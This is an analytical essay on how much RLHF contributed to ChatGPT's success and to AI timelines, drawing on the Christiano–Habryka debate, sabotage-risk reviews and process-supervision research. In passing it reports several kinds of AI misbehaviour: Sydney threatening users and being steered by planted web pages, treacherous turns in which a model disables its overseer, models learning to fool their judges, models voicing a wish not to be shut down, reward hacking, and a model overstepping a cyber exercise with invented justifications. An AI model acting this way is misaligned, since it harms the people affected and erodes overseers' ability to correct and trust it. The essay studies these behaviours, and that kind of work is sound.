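In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as further evidence. Relying on guesses by the writer Gwern, he believed Microsoft had trained Sydney for a few months with the next best method after RLHF. He thought the resulting product was not economically viable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

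One commenter instead concluded from Gwern's account that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney much worse than supervised training on highly rated data allows. The commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, though Google had trained LaMDA without RLHF too. Habryka granted that poor data was a plausible explanation but doubted it enough to offer a bet. He expected that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would be much worse than ChatGPT's.

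Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It could read search results, and some users planted web pages for it to find, which let them steer it in a way ChatGPT's users could not. It also had a different base model, which OpenAI told *MIT Technology Review* was one of its "next-generation models" that Microsoft had customized for search. Given these differences, and because we can only guess how Sydney was trained, we can't use it to determine how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Sydney does show that a powerful model in a convenient chat window can still go badly wrong. The training has to be good, whichever method the developer uses, and Christiano's list of causes tends to understate that.

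LaMDA is better evidence that supervised training can produce fluent conversation. Schulman described LaMDA and Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, as something like base models specialized for chat, and very good at it. But he thought of them as systems for fun that could take on a character and stay in it, while ChatGPT could help a programmer reorganize code. Google had not offered LaMDA to the public as OpenAI had offered ChatGPT, so its lack of a mass audience isn't evidence about its training.

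Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, had an audience. A participant in the discussion under Christiano's post noted that people seemed impressed with it and that it appeared to create its characters mostly through prompts and fine-tuning on role-play, but conceded that the company might have used RLHF on its underlying models. Invented characters can also make things up without disappointing users, so a method that is good enough for role-play may not be good enough for a general assistant.

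Anthropic had trained a conversational assistant with RLHF before ChatGPT appeared, but it did not release one to the public until 2023. At least two companies therefore had the technique in 2022, and the one that became famous was OpenAI, which put a free chatbot on the web. This counts against treating RLHF as a sufficient explanation for ChatGPT's success, though it does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had released its assistant first.

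### What the builders say

Several of the people who made ChatGPT mostly agree with Christiano about why it succeeded. A few months after the launch, Heaven interviewed four of them for *MIT Technology Review* (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, 2023). Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities did not differ substantially from its predecessors' on standard benchmarks, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, and that the team did not know why the chatbot had spread so fast.

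Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT offered "fundamentally the same technology", and that RLHF was perhaps a small difference between them. Ryan Lowe, who worked on InstructGPT, found it funny that GPT-3.5 had been available much earlier in the year but became popular only once it was free and presented as an assistant.

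These people are the best informed about ChatGPT, but they were explaining its surprising success after the fact. Some of them compare it with the models on the API, which had already learned from human demonstrations and ratings, so when they call the technology the same, they can't mean that a base model would have done as well. In the same interview, Leike gave alignment a large part of the credit. He said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable, but that OpenAI had made it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it".

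Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public. Schulman thought an outsider could have made something "decently close" if GPT-3.5 had been available there. One round of training on human-written text would not have been enough. Even excellent human writing is hard for a model to fit, because some of it is beyond what the model can produce. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and trained it on the corrected versions. Schulman said this would look a bit more like reinforcement learning and would have got "pretty close", but would not have been trivial.

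OpenAI had given a related reason at the launch. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a person writing a demonstration relies on what the person knows. Suppose a trainer writes a confident, correct answer about an obscure battle that the model knows nothing about. The model can't learn the battle's whole history from one example, and may instead learn to sound confident about battles. If people correct or rank the model's own answers, they can teach it to admit ignorance. Both RLHF and the repeated editing that Schulman described have this advantage over simple imitation.

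Schulman also thought that another OpenAI model, trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT, would have come "decently close" if it had been given a chat interface. He presumably meant text-davinci-003. He said it was good at poetry and other writing, but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and recognizing its own limits. That model had also been trained with RLHF, so something else must explain ChatGPT's advantage over it, most likely the dialogue data. Liam Fedus, who also helped build ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

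The chat format helped the trainers as well as the users. Schulman recalled that completing a text in a nice or helpful way had been a poorly defined task, which confused both the model and the people labelling the data. But most people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so labellers found chat responses easier to judge, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality. The effects of the format and the feedback can't be fully separated, because the format improved the feedback.

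The builders' accounts give Habryka some support, because they suggest that RLHF may have influenced OpenAI's decision to release a chatbot at all. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that training on human preferences had taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests automatically. Schulman said that the team went ahead with the launch after checking that the chatbot seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other models. If RLHF made that difference, it may have affected the decision. But Agarwal also said that GPT-3.5, which was already on sale, could generate all the unwanted outputs found in testing. OpenAI had evidently been willing to sell developers a model with those faults, though offering one to the whole public under its own name was a bigger risk.

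### Replacements for RLHF since 2022

Later research made it much easier to do without reinforcement learning. The best-known alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the same human comparisons as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. RLHF looks for a language model that maximizes r − β ln(p / p₀), the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For the model that does this best, the reward of any answer must equal β ln(p / p₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The developer can therefore put β ln(p / p₀) in place of the reward in the formula for the reward model's loss, where the constant cancels out:

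loss = −ln σ(β ln(p_chosen / p₀_chosen) − β ln(p_rejected / p₀_rejected)).

Training then adjusts the language model directly, much as supervised fine-tuning does. At the start, p equals p₀ for both answers, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

*InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes two more methods from the same period. Identity policy optimization (IPO) also learns directly from pairs of answers without assuming a reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs, and a thumbs-up button provides roughly that.

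All this makes it more plausible that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. But the new methods appeared after ChatGPT, so they were not available for OpenAI to use in 2022. DPO was also derived from the mathematics of RLHF, so it is weak evidence of what would have been possible if nobody had worked on RLHF. And all of these methods still learn from people's judgments about which answers are good.

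By 2025, developers commonly combined several kinds of training. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained Tülu 3 405B with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Automatic checks work well for mathematics and code, but a program cannot simply verify that a letter of condolence is kind or that an explanation is clear, so developers still use preferences for such things. This recipe uses reinforcement learning mainly to improve skills, and it learns human preferences through DPO, which does not need reinforcement learning. This supports Christiano's view that the original technique had workable substitutes, at least after researchers had a few years to develop them.

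The RLHF Book's 2026 lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* presents ChatGPT as the point at which RLHF made models even easier to use. It credits ChatGPT with direct, conversational answers, a helpful and concise style, and a product that people could use every day. This fairly describes what changed for users, except for "concise", since OpenAI itself complained about wordiness. It is less secure as an explanation, because one would also expect supervised training on conversations to produce conversational answers.

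Training after pretraining also continued to matter to users after ChatGPT became well known. In 2024, Patel said that the then-current GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on a rating scale based on users' preferences, and Schulman attributed most of the gain to this later training. A 100-point lead on such a scale means winning about 64% of comparisons. Schulman listed better data, more data, new kinds of annotation and repeated rounds of deployment among the causes, so again we can't tell how much of the gain came from RLHF alone.

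### How much credit RLHF deserves

No percentage can exactly measure how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success, because the causes of that success depended on each other. If OpenAI had put a raw base model on a free website, most visitors would have left when it responded to their questions with more questions. If OpenAI had offered a well-trained assistant only through the API, it would have been inaccessible to most people. OpenAI would have lost most of its audience in either case, so if we credit each factor with everything that would have been lost without it, the shares add up to well over 100%. A more useful question is how popular ChatGPT would have been if OpenAI had replaced RLHF with the best alternative it had in 2022.

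ChatGPT would probably have been nearly as popular without reinforcement learning. Schulman's testimony is the strongest evidence, since he knew the system and was describing a specific alternative, and text-davinci-002 shows that OpenAI already had a supervised method that worked fairly well. The InstructGPT experiment is the best reason for doubt, because raters clearly preferred the model with reinforcement learning. Without it, ChatGPT might have appeared some months later, or made more embarrassing mistakes in its first weeks. But the public in November 2022 was comparing ChatGPT with much weaker chatbots or with nothing, and a somewhat worse version would still have astonished people. On this evidence, RLHF in the narrow sense deserves a modest share of the credit, well short of the "most" that Habryka gave it.

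This conclusion is a weaker defence of alignment research as a whole. The alternative to RLHF also consisted of teaching a model from human demonstrations and ratings, and at OpenAI much of that work came from the alignment team. Lowe told Arize that Christiano, who managed the team at the time, wrote the document that first proposed InstructGPT. Without any of what this project taught OpenAI about making models follow instructions, ChatGPT as people knew it in 2022 is hard to imagine. Other researchers had begun to train models on instructions by 2021, as FLAN and T0 show, so OpenAI would soon have had the basic idea anyway. But raters liked models trained on the FLAN and T0 datasets much less than OpenAI's own supervised model, and someone would still have had to discover that the training examples should come from what customers ask.

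## What did research on human feedback cost in time, and what did safety gain?

If RLHF deserves a modest share of the credit for ChatGPT, it is also modestly responsible for any effect ChatGPT had on the pace of AI. In early 2023 Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate that effect in weeks. Their numbers are guesses, as both said, but they explained enough of their reasoning to show which assumptions matter.

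### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first thought the figure unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation. He also thought that crediting GPT-3, good chips, Google's decisions and many other causes with effects that large would add up to far more investment than existed.

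Christiano then found a flaw in his own second objection. Independent causes partly cancel out. If a hundred of them each push investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical combined swing is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. So one product could account for $10 billion and still leave room for the other causes.

The two had also been thinking of different totals. Habryka meant everything that companies and governments would spend on AI in 2023, which he estimated at $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of that would go to startups and other new organizations, and the rest would be spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of Habryka's total, and Christiano said he could probably agree to an increase of this size.

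Doubling investment does not double progress, so Christiano guessed that 2–5% more money for one year would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week. If progress were proportional to investment, the figure would be 2–5% of 52 weeks, or 1.0–2.6 weeks. He guessed that a lasting increase would bring it forward by perhaps one or two weeks, and he estimated 1–4 weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole.

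Habryka multiplied the effect by 3–5 because he thought much of the money would go directly into building general AI. He had long guessed that a dollar spent that way speeds up powerful AI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. The two guesses are consistent if about a tenth of all AI investment was aimed at general AI. The average dollar then has the same effect as 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 dollars spent on applications. A dollar spent entirely on general AI counts for 10, or 5.3 times the average, and a dollar split evenly between the two counts for 5.5, or 2.9 times the average.

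Multiplying 1.0–2.6 weeks by 3–5 gives 3–13 weeks. Habryka raised this to 8–16 weeks because he expected the extra money to attract more money, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. The middle of his range is about five times the middle of Christiano's, and the multiplier alone could explain most of that gap. After UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. The same increase would bring his range to 12–24 weeks.

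| Estimate | What it covers | Effect on timelines | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka, early 2023 | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 2–5% more investment, mostly aimed at general AI; more money follows; a small chance of a much fiercer race |
| Christiano, early 2023 | ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 2–5% more investment, with diminishing returns; the public would soon have noticed AI anyway |
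| Christiano, later footnote | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | He sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so on his numbers RLHF shortened AI timelines by at least 4–8 weeks. If RLHF accounts for only a quarter of the impact, his range becomes 2–4 weeks and Christiano's becomes two days to a week.

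Christiano added the footnote after readers, including Nielsen, interpreted his views in very different ways. He guessed "wildly" that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. His arithmetic is correct, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called this a big acceleration in some sense and did not want to dismiss it as unimportant.

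### The same sum with published figures

We now have better data on investment than Habryka did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds up takeovers, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings involving AI companies worldwide. The total fell from $253 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2023, returned to $253 billion in 2024 and rose to $582 billion in 2025. These figures leave out what companies spend on their own AI projects, which Habryka included.

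Some of his guesses look good. He put funding for startups and new organizations at $100 billion, and private funding in 2023 came to about $104 billion. He also assumed that investment typically varies by about 50% from year to year, and from 2021 to 2025 the average yearly change, up or down, was 54%. His figure for spending inside the large companies is harder to check. A commenter calculated that $50 billion for a single company would pay for about 55,000 new staff and their equipment, and guessed that the major companies together would spend only about that much.

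The table below redoes the sum on several assumptions. It treats progress as proportional to investment, so diminishing returns would reduce every figure.

| Assumption | Extra investment | Weeks saved | Weeks with Habryka's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's total for 2023, $200–500 billion | 2–5% | 1.0–2.6 | 3–13 |
| Published deals only, $201 billion | 5% | 2.6 | 8–13 |
| Published deals plus Habryka's guess for companies' own spending, $301–601 billion | 1.7–3.3% | 0.9–1.7 | 3–9 |
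| An increase that lasts three years | 2–5% | 3–8 | 9–39 |

The new totals barely change the result, which depends much more on how long the increase lasted. Investment fell in 2023, but most of the drop was in takeovers, and investment might have fallen further without ChatGPT, so the drop doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT did start the later boom, a calculation that covers only 2023 misses most of its effect.

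The highest figure in the table, 39 weeks, is too high even on Habryka's reasoning, because the multiplier of 3–5 made sense only while little AI investment was aimed at general AI. Generative AI attracted nearly half of private AI investment in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If all of that money counts as aimed at general AI, the average dollar is already worth 5.5 application dollars and the multiplier cannot exceed 1.8.

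Christiano preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. He thought the public would otherwise have discovered how good language models were when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If the same boom would have started then, the effect on timelines is

weeks saved = 15 × (1 − pace without the boom / pace with the boom).

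A boom that makes progress 25% faster saves three weeks, one that doubles the pace saves seven and a half, and no boom can save more than fifteen. Christiano's 1–4 weeks corresponds to a boom that speeds up progress by 7–36%. Even Habryka's eight weeks requires a boom that more than doubles the pace, which is possible given what happened to investment in 2025. GPT-4 might also have caused much less excitement if OpenAI had offered it only to programmers, in which case fifteen weeks is too short.

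If the boom merely started earlier, the world lost some of the quiet period before it, when few people were working on the dangers of AI. This is why Christiano did not think bringing a ChatGPT-style boom forward by a week did much harm. He thought it might even have been good, because so little happened in a week of 2018 to reduce the risk. The loss is more serious if extra money speeds up progress in the later years, because safety researchers then have less time with the most capable models.

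### Would others have developed RLHF?

Christiano says that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His main evidence is that Schulman, who specialized in reinforcement learning, turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thinks Schulman would have done this without any earlier work on RLHF, and would have come up with the same method or something equally good.

Habryka was not persuaded by this example because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully to him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that, since Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more persuaded by RLHF teams at organizations independent of Christiano's group, but he knew of no capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of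 its staff had come from OpenAI.

DeepMind could not easily have provided an independent example either, because its researchers had worked with OpenAI's on the 2017 paper and Irving later moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Habryka said that a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point that companies were slow to take up the idea.

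Christiano's recollections support both sides. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they might have ignored the method for years. But after talking to many people at OpenAI before he began, he thought it implausible that nobody would try reinforcement learning on language models. If companies had never adopted RLHF, he thinks, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

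How much the early research sped up AI development depends on when a substitute would have been ready. OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019 but did not sell access to a model trained with full RLHF until November 2022. If Schulman's team had started from nothing in mid-2020 and needed two years, it would still have been ready for ChatGPT, so the earlier research would not have brought ChatGPT forward. If companies had become interested only after a supervised chatbot embarrassed them in 2023, they might not have had RLHF until 2025.

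A commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was neutral for safety too, and if they would not have, it was harmful because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most work in science and engineering has its effect by making something happen earlier. He added that even if nobody else would have developed RLHF, one would still have to weigh the harm against the benefits.

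Christiano's answer is right, but it applies equally to the harm of bringing a dangerous technology forward. His defence works best if the benefits began long before the harms. Safety researchers could study the method and try to improve on it from 2017, five years before the commercial effects came. In the example where Schulman's team starts in 2020, safety researchers gain a three-year lead without losing any time.

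### Harms that the sums leave out

Habryka was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about lost weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the laboratories then leading the field, and that AI would be much harder to regulate once both had committed to it. He said a race between them was one of his least favourite ways for powerful AI to arrive. Counting lost weeks mostly misses this harm, because two careless companies can make AI more dangerous without making it arrive sooner.

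Another commenter thought large companies might help bring about regulation, because they can afford to comply with rules that would cripple smaller competitors and because sudden advances such as ChatGPT might frighten the public into supporting limits. Later events give some support to each view. Anthropic, a very large company by 2026, helped to pass SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger version. But Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

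Christiano agreed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT might reasonably be called "really destructive". He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they helped train language models in the first place, not that they worked on RLHF. Some researchers did both, so on this view they are still to blame, but for different work.

### What Christiano thinks safety gained

Christiano sees RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could work on harder problems. He expected it to fail eventually, because people cannot always tell whether a clever plan is good. But it was hard to interest anyone in fixing that failure before anyone had built the basic version.

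Several proposed fixes build on RLHF. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges which is right, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate work too difficult for them to check alone. Both require a model to learn from a limited number of expensive judgments, which RLHF first made practical. Christiano thinks either could work for systems somewhat more capable than people.

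Christiano also values the engineering experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that some of these plans are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants, and that people can build complicated things in small steps.

Christiano concedes that much of this early work came too soon. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, a version of GPT-3 with roughly 7 billion parameters. He was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, which implies a model with about four times as many parameters as the full GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that work on small models. He considers this the best argument that the work had little impact,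 and it greatly reduces the value of the three-year lead.

He also claims a benefit from using RLHF to produce realistic failures in the laboratory. One such failure is a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop obeying. Researchers can give a weak AI an even weaker overseer and reward the AI for whatever the overseer approves. If the AI behaves well for a long time and then suddenly disables the overseer to collect the reward, researchers have an example to study.

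One commenter worried that experiments to produce treacherous turns would also advance capabilities. If a weak AI never attacked its overseer because it never learned how, researchers might reward it for exploring. It could then quietly learn about its surroundings and one day take over. This would be a striking example of a treacherous turn, but it would also show that rewarding exploration makes an AI more competent. The commenter accepted that this was already well known. Christiano replied that researchers produce treacherous turns by giving a weak AI the motive for one, without searching for new abilities.

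Convincing examples could also slow development. In a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano predicted that serious but subtle signs of danger would lead developers to delay by three to six months, and that in a typical bad case the delay would be one to two years. Even three months is about the midpoint of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT. If experiments that RLHF made possible caused such a delay, they could make up for the time lost because of the technique. Alfour doubted that developers would take much notice of laboratory failures.

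By 2026 failures were also occurring outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

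Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three similar ones partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the company's models. The models made up convenient justifications for what they did, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults when it released earlier models. Christiano was therefore right that researchers learn about real failures from real systems, but identifying these faults had not been enough to remove them.

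Developers can also dispute what a failure means. Mowshowitz repeats a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic sent Congress a letter that blamed a failure on a faulty test setup rather than misaligned goals, then later backed away from that explanation. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

### Does RLHF hide problems?

Some critics think RLHF makes AI look safer than it is. People reward answers that seem good, so a model may learn to hide its faults. Developers who see fewer faults may then stop looking for deeper ones.

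Christiano accepts that some model behavior looks fine but is bad. He replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the faults. They can also train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results, which shows how a model learns to fool its judges. He thinks it is unreasonably optimistic to expect visible faults to force developers to find deep solutions. He expects they would use a cruder fix or adopt RLHF later.

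His reply is convincing about researchers and about what companies would have done without RLHF, but less so about how people judge the finished product. A customer, a regulator or a company's own board normally sees only the trained model, and its polite answers may persuade them that it is safe. Cruder fixes would also have created some false confidence, but probably less, because they would have left more faults visible.

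A related objection is that RLHF creates new dangers by making a model behave more like an agent with its own goals. Critics cited an Anthropic paper in which models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down. Other commenters noted that large models without RLHF had expressed much the same desire in that paper, so RLHF was at most part of the cause.

### How much protection alignment training gave by 2026

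Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

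In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is no higher because the company's models probably lack strong abilities to do harm in secret, severe misalignment throughout a model would probably have been noticed, and the company's safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

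METR's evaluators agreed with the rating but put little weight on some of these reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public.

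The October review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but removed nothing. The evaluators did not conclude that alignment training is useless. Nobody has an equally capable 2026 model that never learned from human feedback, so nobody can measure how much worse such a model would behave.

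Even so, the review casts doubt on the claim that RLHF has already improved safety enough to justify the time lost. Nine years after the first paper on human preferences, outside evaluators still considered a catastrophe unlikely mainly because the models were too weak to cause one. Models may not stay that weak. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

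## Has other safety research advanced AI capabilities?

RLHF is the best-known case, but some critics have the same worry about safety research in general. In an exchange with Hendrycks soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capability externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

His starting point was that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3% to progress. Many researchers chase the same ideas, and the second team to find something adds little. They also share a limited supply of computing power, so twice as many people can't run twice as many large experiments. Safety researchers should add even less, because they aren't trying to make AI more powerful.

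If the rate of progress is roughly proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power a, the 3% figure means that 1.1^a = 1.03, so a is about 0.31. Suppose that 90 people work on capabilities and 10 on safety. If the ten safety researchers contributed as much to capabilities as any other ten, they would speed up progress by a factor of (100/90)^0.31, or 3.3%. To keep the effect below 1%, each must contribute less than about 30% of what a capabilities researcher does. That is a fairly large amount to contribute by accident, so the estimate of less than 1% is reasonable if Christiano is right about the 3%. If extra researchers matter twice as much as he assumed, the same accidental contributions would speed up progress by about 2%.

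Over ten years, a 1% speed-up brings powerful AI forward by about five weeks. By Habryka's numbers, RLHF alone brought it forward by roughly that much. If those numbers are right, either Christiano's limit is too low or RLHF accounts for nearly all of the speed-up that limit allows.

Christiano called this a rough argument made before looking at the facts of any case. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his 2023 defence of that work, he also accepted that the details of a case could overturn it. The most obvious way is if a few ideas are unusually important. If one idea in a thousand produces most of the benefit, counting researchers is a poor way to tell who had it.

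A commenter on the exchange with Hendrycks made this objection. The commenter thought some of the most valuable ideas came from safety researchers, who were unusually able to picture very advanced AI and looked for more interesting designs than "stack more layers". Their main example was human feedback, and they expected interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to be the next.

Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many such ideas but thought most of them were irrelevant to progress. In his experience, the whole field overvalues cleverness and undervalues spending money on bigger models. He also pointed out that Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, that Alec Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI, and that neither development was connected to alignment.

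A particular case is strong evidence against Christiano's estimate only if safety researchers contributed something that leading models used and that others would not have found soon.

### Process supervision

A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards such a solution because it checks only the final answer. Process supervision gives feedback on every step. Safety researchers liked process supervision because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people approve of, rather than for getting results by any means.

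In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the two methods. They had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to MATH, a collection of difficult school competition problems, and paid people to label the steps. After filtering, they used about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 scores 0.82, but if one step drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25.

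The test was whether a reward model could pick a correct solution from the many GPT-4 had written for the same problem. The table compares the process reward model with an outcome reward model and with a vote that takes the most common answer. The two lower figures for MATH come from Lightman's (2023) talk about the work, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*.

| How the solution was chosen | MATH problems solved | Recent science and mathematics exams |
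|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

These two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of feedback, using their best process model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better, at every amount of data, partly because outcome supervision rewarded right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

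OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", since the safer method also performed better. The result is also limited because the experiment improved only the model that chose among solutions, not the model that wrote them. It did not test what happens when a developer uses step-by-step rewards to train the model that writes the solutions by reinforcement learning, which is how later reasoning models improved.

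It's also debatable whether this was safety research with a side effect. Leike and Schulman co-wrote the paper, and it cited a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun that argued for supervising process on safety grounds. But Lightman said the team, called MathGen, aimed to make language models better at hard reasoning problems, and he came to alignment near the end of the talk. To that extent, the gain in mathematics was the project's purpose and not an externality. Ren and colleagues use the term "safety by association" for the general pattern in which work counts as safety research because well-known safety researchers or safety teams produced it.

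MathGen does connect the project to OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reported that people considered the team instrumental to them. When Lightman and Noam Brown discussed o1, the first of these models, with Sequoia Capital, Brown said that years of research lay behind it and that much of that research had not worked out. A MathGen member, Alex Wei, later helped build OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and described that work in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

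None of this shows that OpenAI used step-by-step rewards to train o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That description is consistent with rewarding steps, final answers or both. An outside analysis, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, argues that scaling up reinforcement learning could explain o1 without any elaborate search through possible solutions.

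DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then showed that a strong reasoning model does not need process rewards. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published four months after o1's release, describes a first version called R1-Zero, which learned from automatic checks of its final answers and of its format. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each one's reward r with the rest of the group:

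advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model isn't told which step went wrong, but training on many questions reinforces the habits that lead to right answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

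DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, a failure called reward hacking. DeepSeek did find process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested, so the two results are compatible. It also warned that its failures did not prove the approach hopeless.

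DeepSeek's success shows that process supervision was unnecessary. Even if step-by-step rewards helped OpenAI, a cheaper method reached similar results within months, so the rewards probably saved little time. DeepSeek may have taken encouragement from o1, however, so its success does not show when somebody would have built a reasoning model if OpenAI had not.

The result also casts doubt on the claim of a negative alignment tax, because developers can now get excellent performance from the outcome rewards that Lightman and colleagues considered less safe, at least where a computer can check the answer. The tax may still be negative for other tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes R1's success without process rewards largely to checkable answers, and notes that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Other researchers have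 tried to make step labels cheaper, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), whose title puts the improvement in reasoning first.

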